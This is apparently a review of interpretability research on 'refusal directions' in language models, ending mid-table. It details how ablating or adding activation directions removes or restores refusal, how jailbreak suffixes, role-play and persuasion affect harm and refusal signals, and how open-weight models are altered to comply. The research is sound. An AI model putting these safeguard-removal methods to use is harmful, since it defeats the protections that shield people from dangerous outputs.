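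Siu and colleagues partly restored refusal in five models whose refusals had been weakened, including two that members of the public had fine-tuned to comply, by adding a refusal direction to their activations. Harmful replies fell by 10 to 20%, with little increase in refusals of harmless requests. Adding a larger multiple of the direction sometimes made the models more compliant again, so refusal doesn't simply increase with the activations' component along that direction.

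Each altered model that works is in effect an informal repetition of the 2024 ablation experiment. The thousands of such models show that the method is practical, but they are poor evidence of how often it fails, because people have little reason to publish a model that still refuses.

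## Is refusal governed by one direction or several?

The claim that a single direction mediates refusal can mean that one direction is enough to control it, that no other direction would work, or that the model represents refusal in one dimension. The 2024 experiments removed and added one direction per model, so they support only the first reading.

A toy model shows how several directions can each pass both of the 2024 tests. Suppose activations have two dimensions, and the later layers add the two coordinates and produce a refusal if the sum is above 4. Harmful requests have the activation (3, 3) and harmless ones (1, 1). Ablating the direction (1, 0) turns (3, 3) into (0, 3), whose sum is 3, so the model complies. Adding three units of it to (1, 1) gives (4, 1), whose sum is 5, so the model refuses. So (1, 0) passes both tests. The direction (0, 1), which is at right angles to it, also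 passes, as does the difference in means, which lies between them. A researcher who found any of these could call it the refusal direction without noticing the others.

Many directions work in the toy model, even though it makes only one calculation, the sum. Finding several refusal directions is therefore not enough to show that a model has several refusal mechanisms.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in tests on two models and five traits, many vectors pointing in different directions had the same effect on behaviour. A vector's effect alone therefore can't show what it represents. Steering still worked, and the paper calls the limitation "representational, not functional".

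### A search by gradient descent

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of computing a difference in means. They began by defining two properties that a refusal direction must have:

- **Monotonic scaling:** the more of the direction researchers add, the more likely the model is to refuse, and the more they subtract, the less likely.
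- **Surgical ablation:** removing the direction makes the model answer harmful requests it used to refuse, but leaves its behaviour on harmless requests alone.

They then wrote a loss function, a number that falls as a direction comes closer to having both properties. The search starts from a random vector r and adjusts it to reduce

L = L_ablation + 0.2 L_addition + L_retain

The first term is large if the model still doesn't answer harmful requests when r is ablated. The second is large if it doesn't refuse harmless requests when r is added. The third measures how much ablating r changes the model's output on harmless requests. The model's weights stay fixed.

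Wollschläger and colleagues tried this on seven chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Ablating the new directions produced harmful answers about as often as ablating the difference in means (80.3% versus 79.7% on Llama 3 8B, for example). The main improvement was fewer side effects. The table shows accuracy on TruthfulQA, the only benchmark on which every model in the 2024 study lost accuracy.

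| Model | No ablation | Difference in means ablated | Gradient direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 42.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 |

On average, the gradient directions reduced the loss of accuracy by 40%. A substantial part of the damage therefore came from how researchers had estimated the direction rather than from removing refusal itself. This is consistent with the difference in means picking up other differences between harmful and harmless prompts along with refusal.

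The original method also had trouble with the Qwen 2.5 family, where most difference-in-means candidates had side effects too large to be useful. In Qwen 2.5 7B, only one combination of layer and token passed the 2024 selection rules. If that one had failed too, a researcher might have concluded that the model had no refusal direction, even though gradient descent finds one.

The new method depends on the old one. Wollschläger and colleagues produced the target answers and target refusals by ablating and adding the difference in means, then trained every direction on those targets. They acknowledge that this may keep the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

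### Concept cones

The next step was to look for whole regions of refusal directions. A concept cone is the set of all directions of the form

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least zero and not all of them zero

where the basis vectors b₁ to bₙ are at right angles to one another and every direction in the set controls refusal. In the toy model, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are the basis of a two-dimensional cone, because every direction between them passes both tests. Negative coefficients would spoil this. The direction (1, −1), for instance, has a dot product of zero with (3, 3), so ablating it leaves a harmful prompt exactly as it was.

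The search for a cone computes the loss for random directions inside the cone and for its basis vectors, which lie at the edges and tend to fail first. Wollschläger and colleagues then sampled 256 directions from each finished cone and ablated them one at a time. They report cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested.

The number of dimensions in a cone depends on how many weak directions one is willing to accept inside it, so five is not the number of dimensions refusal has. In Gemma 2 2B, the least effective directions became much worse when the cone grew from four dimensions to five. In the Qwen 2.5 models, the weakest directions got worse with each added dimension, and faster in the smaller models. Larger models may support larger cones simply because their residual streams have more dimensions (1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5,120 in the 14-billion one).

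The researchers also asked whether the directions in a cone do different things. They sampled several from Gemma 2 2B's four-dimensional cone and kept whichever worked best on each prompt. For comparison, they used a single direction and generated the same number of randomly sampled replies. Using several directions worked better with few attempts, but with many attempts the randomness of the replies mattered more.

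Different directions in the cone therefore seem to succeed on different prompts, but this doesn't require separate mechanisms. The toy model only adds two numbers, yet which direction works still depends on the prompt. For a harmful prompt with the activation (5, 1), ablating (1, 0) leaves a sum of 1 and stops the refusal, while ablating (0, 1) leaves a sum of 5 and doesn't.

### Why right angles don't guarantee independence

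Ablating one direction doesn't immediately change an activation's component along a perpendicular direction. It can change that component in later layers, because each layer computes new values from the old ones. Suppose an activation is (4, 1) and the next layer adds half of the first coordinate to the second, giving (4, 3). If researchers ablate the direction (1, 0) before that layer, the layer receives (0, 1) and adds 0, so the second coordinate stays at 1 instead of rising to 3.

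Wollschläger and colleagues saw this happen in real models. They found a refusal direction at right angles to the difference in means. When they ablated this direction, the activations' cosine similarity with the difference in means also fell in later layers. Ablating the difference in means likewise reduced the activations' similarity with the new direction.

They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions λ and μ meet it if, at every layer considered,

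cos(x, λ) = cos(x₋μ, λ) and cos(x, μ) = cos(x₋λ, μ)

where x₋μ is the activation when the model runs with μ ablated. In words, removing either direction must not change how strongly the activations express the other. The researchers added a penalty for violating this to the loss function and searched again, requiring each new direction to be independent of the difference in means and of all the directions already found.

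The search found several directions. Each stopped many more refusals than a random vector would, though those found later were weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together stopped more refusals, and ablating four or more stopped more than ablating the difference in means. Ablating several difference-in-means vectors from different layers didn't bring the same improvement, so the gain didn't come merely from removing more vectors.

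This is the paper's best evidence against a single direction, because it shows that refusal depends on several signals that don't influence one another. The researchers also conclude that there are several independent mechanisms, which is less certain. Separate signals could still be combined into one final decision, as the two coordinates are in the toy model, where ablating both lowers the sum more than ablating either one alone.

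The independent directions are also less powerful alone. Wollschläger and colleagues trained adversarial suffixes to suppress the first of them, and the suffixes produced harmful answers 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction did. Ablating the difference in means succeeded 53 to 80% of the time across the seven models. The suffixes do show that text can change the component along the new direction, so inputs can reach that part of activation space.

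### Removing several neighbouring directions

Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025), in *SOM Directions are Better than One*, also looked for many directions but didn't require them to be at right angles to each other. They used a self-organising map, a grid of points that spreads over a dataset during training so that neighbours on the grid stay close together in the data. With only one point, the map settles near the average of the data, and subtracting the average of the harmless prompts gives the familiar difference in means. With a four-by-four grid, the same subtraction gives 16 directions, one for each region of the harmful prompts. An automated search then chose two to seven of them to ablate together.

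The table shows how often five of their eight models carried out requests from HarmBench.

| Model | One direction ablated | Best set of two to seven ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 59.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.9% | 96.3% |
| Qwen 14B | 74.8% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 7B | 81.1% | 88.1% |

The comparison favours the larger sets because the search for them covered up to 512 combinations, scored on the models' full replies, while the single direction had no comparable search. The single-direction results are also surprisingly low. Wollschläger and colleagues got harmful answers from Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B about 79% of the time by ablating one difference in means, though they used a different benchmark and judge. On Qwen 7B, where the single direction worked well, removing more directions added only seven percentage points.

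Many of the chosen directions were fairly similar to one another and to the difference in means. Piras and colleagues argue that refusal is spread over a curved region of closely related directions, and that a method requiring directions to be at right angles to one another may discard useful ones. The two accounts are compatible, because any cone of two or more dimensions also contains directions that lie close together.

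### Eleven kinds of refusal

All of these searches started from harmful requests. Joad and colleagues instead varied the reason for refusing. Six of their 11 categories concern safety and content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two concern things the model can't do, including requests that treat it as a person. Two cover questions that are incomplete or have no definite answer, and one comes from a benchmark for over-refusal.

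The directions for these categories differ. The researchers describe cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 as typical, and the median for Gemma 2 9B is 0.57. Some pairs fall well outside that range, such as hate speech and crime at 0.92 and incomplete questions and over-refusal at −0.06. The directions for safety categories resemble one another more than they resemble the rest. Sampling error can't explain the differences, since directions computed from separate samples of one category usually have a similarity above 0.95. If anything, the method makes categories look more alike than they are, because it subtracts an average over the same pool of harmless prompts to compute ten of the 11 directions.

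Yet steering along almost any of the directions had much the same result. At the strength the researchers chose for Gemma, every direction made the model refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and 93% of harmless ones. Differences between directions are easier to see at lower strengths, where the model doesn't refuse nearly everything. At strength 30, the crime direction made Gemma refuse 98% of harmful prompts and 66% of harmless ones. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person gave 95% and 38% at that strength. It needed a higher strength to have almost the same effect as the crime direction, reaching 100% and 66% at strength 60.

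This is what Joad and colleagues mean by a single control knob. Weak steering did make Gemma more selective, but it did so with every direction. On a test set built so that the unsteered model got half the prompts wrong, each direction raised accuracy from 50% to about 83–87% at strength 10. With each one, stronger steering made the model refuse a growing number of harmless prompts. One exception is the direction for incomplete questions, which hardly changed how often Qwen 7B refused.

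The directions differ more in how they make the model refuse. When a model steered along the incomplete-question direction was asked how to steal money from an old lady, it replied that it didn't understand. When steered along the direction for requests that treat it as a person, it replied that it was an AI and not capable of stealing. On Gemma, every refusal from the second direction cited the model's limitations, but on Llama 3 8B the most common reason was still safety.

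Since the categories also differ in topic, the researchers tested whether topic could explain this. They rewrote harmful prompts as requests on the same topic for something a model can't do, then computed a new direction. Refusals citing the model's limitations rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Four of six such rewrites shifted the reason as intended, so the directions seem to depend at least partly on the reason for refusing, not just on the topic.

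### Which prompts make a direction that removes refusal?

Ablation gave less uniform results. For each model, Joad and colleagues pooled the prompts it normally refused from all 11 categories and measured how many refusals disappeared when they ablated a direction.

| Source of the direction | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (WildGuardMix) | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
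| Hate speech | 6.5% | 19.1% | 0.4% |
| Help with crimes | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Requests that treat the model as a person | 1.3% | 19.5% | 0.4% |
| Unsupported requests | 0.9% | 14.5% | 3.1% |
| "Mixed" prompts | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

Most directions taken from a single category removed few refusals. One exception was the over-refusal benchmark's direction on Qwen, which removed 74% of refusals according to the main results and 92% according to the appendix. The paper says the direction in the last row came from prompts sampled in turn from every category, and treats its success as evidence of a shared refusal component.

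The detailed results in the appendix don't support that description. Plain sampling from each category in turn, with three prompts per category, removed only 35% to 46% of refusals on average. The figures in the last row match the best recipe for each model. For Llama and Gemma, that recipe used short questions that the model had refused bluntly, drawn from across the categories, and the figures are the best of five random draws. For Qwen, it used 32 harmful prompts from WildGuardMix alone, not a mixture of categories.

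The first row also comes from WildGuardMix. On Qwen, two directions from this dataset removed 12.5% and 87.1% of refusals. One recipe filters prompts by whether the model itself refused them, and the other by a refusal label in the dataset. Because the gap is so large, the low figures for single categories are hard to interpret. They may reflect an unlucky choice of prompts rather than a category whose refusals share little with the others.

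The paper states that ablating the safety direction suppresses safety refusals, yet the safety directions in the table remove very few. The two results probably come from different directions that share a name. The paper's statement rests on a separate test, in which many refusals unrelated to safety remained. Ablating the direction used in that test left Gemma refusing none of the hate-speech or crime prompts. The curated WildGuardMix direction had a similar effect on Gemma, removing 96% of refusals in the safety and content-policy group and 25% of the rest. The direction in the table's first row removed only 2.5% of refusals in the safety and content-policy group.

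Even with the better direction, Llama still refused 43% of the prompts in one safety category. The researchers had chosen these prompts because Gemma refused them, so the figure doesn't measure how much Llama's refusal rate fell.

### A shared core with specialised parts

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to explain why steering with different refusal directions has much the same effect. In each category, they averaged the directions of the ten latents most closely linked to refusal. Steering with this average raised refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, as the ordinary directions had. Using ten random latents instead had a much weaker effect.

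They then compared longer lists of 1,000 latents per category and found that most entries recurred across categories. They propose that these shared latents form a core that makes the model refuse, while more specialised ones determine the kind of refusal. For example, one specialised latent responds to requests for drawings and another to demands for predictions about exact dates. Each refusal direction would be a different blend of the core and some specialised latents. Adding any of these directions would strengthen the core, which would explain why directions at wide angles to each other have similar effects.

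The paper reports that all 11 lists share a core of 878 to 893 latents, depending on the layer, but its own pairwise comparison shows two categories sharing only 731 at one layer. The core at that layer can't be larger than 731, because any latent common to all the lists must also be common to those two. Each list also contains 1,000 latents, while the method steers with only ten, so the overlap is little evidence of whether the categories share the few latents that matter most.

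The labels for individual latents are uncertain too. GPT-4 generated them from the prompts that activated each latent most. It labelled one latent as commissioned harmful messages when given prompts from all the datasets, but as requests for unsupported formats when given only prompts about the model's abilities. The latent may respond to something these two kinds of request have in common, or one of the labels may be wrong.

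### Control and representation

A model could represent refusal in many dimensions and still be controllable through one. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe such a structure in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse a set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) and found the directions in which this training had changed the activations most. The direction of largest change predicted whether the model would refuse, and removing it at layer 25 eliminated the refusals the model had learned.

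Smaller changes at right angles to the main direction had narrower roles. One responded to words such as "imagine" and "hypothetical" and worked against the main direction. Another responded to jailbreaks that set an imaginary scene and told the model to begin by cheerfully agreeing. Removing this direction stopped the model from refusing that type of jailbreak but not others. The study covers only what one round of training added, and the training data included these jailbreaks, so directions specific to them are not surprising. Still, it shows how one direction can govern refusal while several others influence it.

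Measuring how much activations vary can't establish how many directions are needed to control refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that explaining 80% of the variation in activations takes substantially more principal components for over-refusals than for refusals of harmful requests, and suggests that a few directions may therefore not capture over-refusal. But activations also vary with topic, length and wording, and much of that variation may be unrelated to whether the model refuses.

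Whether refusal is governed by one direction or several matters to people who remove refusals from open-weight models, because each extra direction they ablate also removes something else from the model. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), a study of such removal, reviews the dispute and concludes that a multi-dimensional representation "does not establish that multi-directional removal is necessary".

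In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested how many dimensions are needed to control refusal. They define steering dimensionality as the smallest number of dimensions that gives reliable control, both when researchers add the directions and when they ablate them. Control should improve up to that number and then level off. They compared one, two, three and five dimensions on Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, and counted an intervention as successful only if the reply was also coherent.

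For refusals of harmful requests, one dimension was enough, and adding more brought little or no improvement. This is the best evidence for the 2024 claim, although it comes from two fairly small models and 50 test prompts per condition. Three ways of computing the direction worked on Qwen and two on Llama, and the researchers conclude that distinct directions can give comparable control, so the result doesn't support the idea of a unique direction.

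They also studied models that refuse harmless questions because the prompt tells them to refuse everything. Ablating even five dimensions had little effect on Llama's refusals and made many of Qwen's replies incoherent. The researchers conclude that this kind of refusal has a much richer geometry. A simpler possible explanation is that they took these directions from the end of finished replies, whereas the successful ones came from the requests. Panickssery and colleagues' refusal vector, which also came from a point after the answer, was similarly weak.

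The same experiments are relevant to the Llama 2 anomaly, in which a safety-minded system prompt restored many refusals after researchers had removed the direction. Wang, Miehling and colleagues told their models to decline harmful requests, but ablating one direction still suppressed the refusals. Safety instructions therefore don't always protect a model from ablation, which makes it more likely that Llama 2's resistance came from how its developers trained it to treat system prompts.

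## Does the direction carry refusal, harmfulness or something else?

In the 2024 study, almost all the requests that models refused were harmful, and almost all the ones they answered were harmless. The two sets also came from different collections, so they differed in topic and tone. A difference in means between the sets can reflect refusal, harmfulness, topic and tone together.

Suppose one coordinate of a model's activations tracks how harmful a request is, and another tracks whether the model is about to refuse. If refused harmful requests average (4, 4) and answered harmless ones average (0, 0), the difference in means is (4, 4), an equal mixture of harm and refusal. If refused harmless requests average (0, 4), subtracting the mean for answered harmless ones gives (0, 4), which is refusal alone. To separate the two signals, researchers therefore need harmful requests that the model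 answers or harmless requests that it refuses.

### Two positions in the prompt

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected harmful requests that chat models answered and harmless requests that they refused. They used three models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. Many of the harmful requests came from a benchmark that includes categories models often fail to refuse. The harmless ones came from XSTest, a set of innocent questions containing alarming words. For example, Llama 3 refused to explain how to "strangle" options, a trading strategy.

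The researchers compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the template text that follows it. They had noticed that the models refused less when the template tokens were deleted. Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 96% to 58.9%, and the other two models' rates fell by 15 to 17 percentage points. This alone is weak evidence about where refusal arises, because a chat model without its template is receiving input in an unfamiliar format.

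The mismatched cases are more informative. At each position, Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations for refused harmful requests (μ₁) and for answered harmless ones (μ₂), then scored every mismatched request x:

s = cos(x, μ₁) − cos(x, μ₂)

A positive score means the request is closer to the refused harmful group. At the last instruction token, answered harmful requests mostly scored above zero and refused harmless ones below it, so the activations grouped requests by harm. At the last template token the pattern reversed, and the activations grouped requests by whether the model refused. In Llama 2 the reversal appeared only in the later layers.

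Arditi and colleagues took all their candidate directions from template tokens. If this result holds generally, the direction they found is closer to a refusal signal than to a judgement of harm, although they couldn't have distinguished the two with their prompts.

### Asking the model whether a request is harmful

Zhao and colleagues then computed a difference in means at each position, calling the first a harmfulness direction and the second a refusal direction. In Llama 2, the two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding the harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective on the other two models.

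Since both directions can cause refusals, refusal rates can't show whether they do different things. The researchers therefore followed each request by asking the model whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". If a direction makes the model treat a harmless request as harmful, the answer should change from "No" to "Certainly". If it only makes the model more likely to refuse, the answer should stay "No".

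Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests switched many answers from "No" to "Certainly", and subtracting it from harmful requests switched answers from "Certainly" to "No". The same interventions with the refusal direction mostly left answers to harmless requests at "No" and left answers to harmful requests at "Certainly".

The first pair of results is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's verdict. The second pair is harder to interpret because the refusal direction may just push the model towards negative words. In that case, adding it would produce "No" even if the verdict had changed, and subtracting it would produce "Certainly". This seems to be part of what happens, because subtracting it from harmless requests also tended to produce "Certainly". The researchers also added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but the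 refusal direction to every token. They did this because adding the refusal direction to the request alone had almost no effect.

A later attempt to repeat the test, in Reblitz-Richardson's *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), gave mixed results. Adding a harm direction switched 33% of Qwen2.5 14B's verdicts. In Llama 3.1 8B, it switched 23% in a first run but none in a second, which used vectors of matched length and a random direction as a control.

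The harmfulness direction also varies with the type of harm. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions. Subtracting this harmfulness direction switched all of the model's verdicts on hate, harassment and violence to "No". Subtracting the one for adult content had the same effect, but the one for political campaigning switched only 32% of them.

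"Harmfulness" may be too general a name for this signal. When Zhao and colleagues used the signal from Qwen2 to detect harmful text in a content-moderation dataset, it caught between 20% and 51% of cases, depending on the category. Adding about 50 examples from the relevant category raised this to between 83% and 95%. The original signal seems to reflect the kinds of harmful request used to compute it more than harm in general.

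### Do jailbreaks hide the harm or only stop the refusal?

If harm and refusal are separate signals, a jailbreak could work by weakening either one. Zhao and colleagues took jailbreak prompts that had succeeded and checked whether the harmfulness signal still classified them as harmful:

| Model | Adversarial suffix | Role-play or similar template | Persuasive rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 100% | 41.6% |
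| Llama 3 8B | 91.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100% | 53.5% | 75.0% |

Persuasion hid the harm more often than suffixes did, which makes sense because it rewrites the request as something respectable, such as a cybersecurity exercise. Nearly all the requests with suffixes still counted as harmful, although the models no longer refused them. But this comparison doesn't include harmless requests with suffixes, so a detector that classifies any strange text as harmful would also score well on the harmful requests with suffixes.

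Fine-tuning a model to comply had a similar effect. After training on up to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, a model accepted new harmful requests, but its harmfulness signal hardly changed. This suggests that a developer could monitor the signal even in a model that no longer refuses.

Researchers had disagreed about what the direction carries before anyone separated the two positions. Zou and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction in Vicuna 13B and found that it still distinguished harmful instructions from harmless ones over 90% of the time when they added a jailbreak. This was true for a suffix that usually got past the model's refusals and for an instruction to begin with "Sure here's", which got past them about half the time. They concluded that the model still recognised the harm and complied for some other reason. However, their harmful and harmless instructions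 came from different datasets, so the direction might have reflected differences in style as well as harm.

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026, first released in 2024), Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful question as a harmless one with most of the same words, which removes much of the difference in topic and style. Using 26 types of jailbreak and seven models, including a version of Vicuna 13B, they found that effective jailbreaks lowered the harmfulness reading in most of the models. They found no clear relation between how far a jailbreak lowered the reading and how often it succeeded.

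The two results are compatible because one measures whether a request is classified as harmful, while the other measures how much the signal changes. Suppose harmful requests normally have a reading of 10 and harmless ones 2, with the boundary at 6. A jailbreak that lowers a harmful request's reading from 10 to 7 weakens the signal a lot, but the request is still classified as harmful.

Ball and colleagues also have evidence that jailbreaks do more than lower the harmfulness reading. For each type of jailbreak, they averaged the change it caused in activations. The resulting vectors resembled one another, with average similarities between 0.49 and 0.66 across the four models they studied most closely, and subtracting one type's vector could stop other types from working. The vectors remained almost as similar after the researchers removed the harmfulness direction from them. The jailbreaks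 must therefore have something in common besides a lower harmfulness reading.

The most recent evidence on suffixes comes from *From Stories to Features* (2026), which uses a dictionary of concept vectors to see which concepts a suffix strengthens or weakens at the last template token. Across the models tested, suffixes moved activations towards concepts such as harmful-content generation and secret disclosure. Because this token comes just before the reply, these concepts may reflect what the model is about to write rather than how it assessed the request. The result therefore does not necessarily contradict the idea that suffixes make requests look harmless.

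The suffix that Arditi and colleagues studied lowered the refusal direction at the last token, where refusal appears according to Zhao and colleagues. This suggests that the suffix suppressed refusal, but it doesn't show whether the model still registered the harm. Both kinds of failure seem to occur in other languages. Ifebi and colleagues attribute many unsafe answers to the model registering harm too weakly along the refusal direction, but when they wrote languages that use non-Latin scripts in Latin letters, the harm signal itself seemed to collapse.

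### Refusing for lack of knowledge

Models also refuse questions they can't answer, such as harmless questions about invented people. Anything these refusals share with safety refusals is therefore unlikely to be a representation of harm.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 sets of four prompts to make this comparison. The four prompts in a set share a topic and format. One template, for instance, asks how to find a phone number:

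- In the knowledge refusal, the target is fictional or otherwise impossible to look up.
- In the safety refusal, the target is real but sensitive.
- Each refusal prompt has a control with a small edit that makes the question answerable or benign.

The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, plus a version of each further trained to refuse on both knowledge and safety grounds. They kept a set of four prompts only if all six models refused the two refusal prompts and answered the two controls. They then subtracted each control's activations at the last prompt token from those of its matching refusal prompt, which gave a knowledge-refusal direction and a safety-refusal direction.

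The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79, depending on the model, at the layer where they agreed most. That is higher than the 0.4 to 0.6 that Joad and colleagues found typical of their 11 categories. Some of the gap may be due to closer matching by subject, because categories with different subjects give directions that also reflect those differences. The studies also used different models and layers, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

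Son and colleagues also split each direction into a part shared with the other and a remainder. The shared part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95 and the remainder 0.32 to 0.39. These lengths add no information because they can be calculated from the cosine similarity. For two unit vectors with similarity c, the shared part lies midway between them and has length √((1 + c)/2), and the remainder has length √((1 − c)/2).

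Their classifier test adds some evidence. They trained a probe to tell safety refusals from their controls, and it was right 81% to 86% of the time on knowledge refusals. A probe trained on knowledge refusals was right only 58% to 63% of the time on safety refusals, when guessing would give about 50%. The knowledge probe was about 95% accurate on its own kind of prompt, so it may have relied on a cue that safety prompts lack, such as an unfamiliar name.

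The researchers conclude that earlier layers commit the model to refusing and later layers specify the reason. This resembles Joad and colleagues' account of a shared core with more specialised parts. The result is also the best evidence that the direction at the end of the prompt carries something about refusal itself. The matching can't exclude every alternative, because both controls replace an unusual target with an ordinary one, and that difference could contribute to the similarity.

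### Which moral information does refusal depend on?

A model's refusal might come from evaluating whether a request is right or wrong, or from signs of harm in the request. Reblitz-Richardson tried to distinguish these possibilities in OLMo-3 7B, an open model with public checkpoints from throughout its training.

The study collected directions that separate moral from neutral text in three datasets of stories, fables and ethical scenarios. It then used 42 pairs of closely matched requests that lead the model to opposite moral judgements. For each pair, it copied part of the activations from one request into the run on the other and measured how far the readings for refusal and moral judgement moved. The table gives each movement as a fraction of the movement produced by copying the whole difference in activations.

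| Moral directions copied | Effect on moral judgement | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Copying more moral directions kept increasing the effect on judgement, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about a quarter. Copying a single harm direction had an effect of 0.33 on refusal. So refusal in this model seems to depend mostly on a narrow harm signal and on information outside the moral directions, even though the model uses more moral information when judging.

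The difference between the two columns is uncertain because, with only 42 pairs, the confidence interval for the study's overall comparison of the two readings includes zero. OLMo-3 also rarely refuses (about 17% of the most severe requests in one test), so the experiment measures movement along a refusal direction more than actual refusals.

The result was different in Llama 3.1 8B, where copying the moral directions had an effect of 0.85 on refusal and 0.79 on judgement, compared with 0.59 on refusal for the harm direction alone. Ablating Llama's refusal direction also lowered its accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60%, while ablating random directions left it at about 75%. In OLMo-3, ablating the refusal direction removed the refusals but lowered accuracy only from 75% to 73%. A refusal direction may therefore be nearly separate from moral judgement in one model but not in another.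 The result for Qwen2.5 7B, from 19 pairs, was inconclusive.

### What exists before safety training?

Arditi and colleagues found that their directions already separated harmful from harmless prompts in base models. The directions could still have represented refusal in those models, because base models also refuse some harmful requests. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that three base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average and 3% of harmless ones, compared with 90% and 3% for the corresponding chat models.

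In two of the three base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the refusal direction behaved much as it does in chat models. Adding the direction from either the base or the chat model increased the base model's refusals, and ablating it nearly eliminated them. Safety training seems to have strengthened a mechanism these models already had.

One objection is that these two "base" models may have learned refusal from chatbots. Developers trained both after ChatGPT's stock apologies had spread across the web, and commenters under the post pointed out that they also filter pre-training text or add synthetic data to it. The third model, LLaMA 1 7B, is a better test because its web data predates ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, though in short, blunt statements, and ablation didn't stop these refusals. Steering it with its own refusal direction often made it say it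 didn't understand or couldn't help. A comment under the post reports that Pythia 12B, trained on a public and well-documented dataset, refused 13% of harmful requests.

Reblitz-Richardson made a more direct comparison using OLMo-3's checkpoints. The refusal direction in the base model had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the one in the finished chat model, though chance would rarely produce a value above 0.07. Estimation error can't explain the low similarity, because each direction barely changed when recomputed from half the prompts. The similarity stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 over 13 checkpoints late in pre-training. In this model, safety training seems to have built most of the refusal direction, starting from a weak precursor.

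The studies may have reached different results because they used different models or measured different things. Kissane and colleagues tested whether a direction works in both versions of a model, while Reblitz-Richardson measured whether the two versions' directions are parallel. Vectors at wide angles to each other can have similar effects on refusal, so a direction from one version might work well in the other even when the two versions' directions are far from parallel.

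### Zero is not a neutral value

The direction's meaning also depends on which value along it represents no refusal. Directional ablation sets the component along r̂ to zero, but *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* points out that zero doesn't necessarily represent no refusal. Typical activations can lie far from the origin, so activations on harmless prompts may have a substantial component along r̂. Ablation would then move them to a region the model's activations rarely occupy.

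The correction removes the component and puts back the average for harmless prompts, ν:

x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx) + r̂(r̂ᵀν)

An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, which here is the last term. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the harmless prompts average 2.8 along r̂. Plain ablation moved the harmful prompt (6, 7) to (0.48, −0.36). Adding back 2.8 × (0.6, 0.8) gives (2.16, 1.88), close to the harmless average of (2, 2). The harmless prompt (1, 3) moves only slightly, to (0.88, 2.84), whereas plain ablation would have moved it to (−0.8, 0.6).

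Adding αr to the formula also lets researchers set the level of refusal. Unlike ordinary activation addition, this sets the component to the same value on every prompt, which is the average for harmless prompts at α = 0 and the average for harmful prompts at α = 1.

In tests on ten models, the method controlled refusal more consistently than activation addition, though not perfectly. In Llama 3 8B, the best settings were about −0.5 and 1.5 instead of 0 and 1, so matching the average component didn't quite reproduce the behaviour.

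The correction mattered most in a version of RWKV v5, a recurrent network rather than a transformer. Plain ablation made the model produce strings of numbers and broken words, while corrected ablation produced coherent text that complied with the request. The researchers inspected the activations and found that plain ablation was too strong an intervention in this model, unlike in Llama 2.

Among transformers, the benefit of resetting the component to its average on harmless prompts seems to vary. In Siu and colleagues' comparison, this worked better than ordinary ablation on some models and worse on others. But they reset it at only one layer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reset itself.

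## On which models does the one-direction account fail?

The one-direction account fails most clearly so far on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI that writes out a chain of thought before it answers. In September 2026, Reblitz-Richardson computed refusal directions for the model from three places in the text, then ablated each direction and counted how many refusals disappeared on a new and varied set of requests.

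| Source of the direction | Result of ablating it |
|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 4% of refusals became coherent, compliant answers |
| Last token of the chain of thought | None did |
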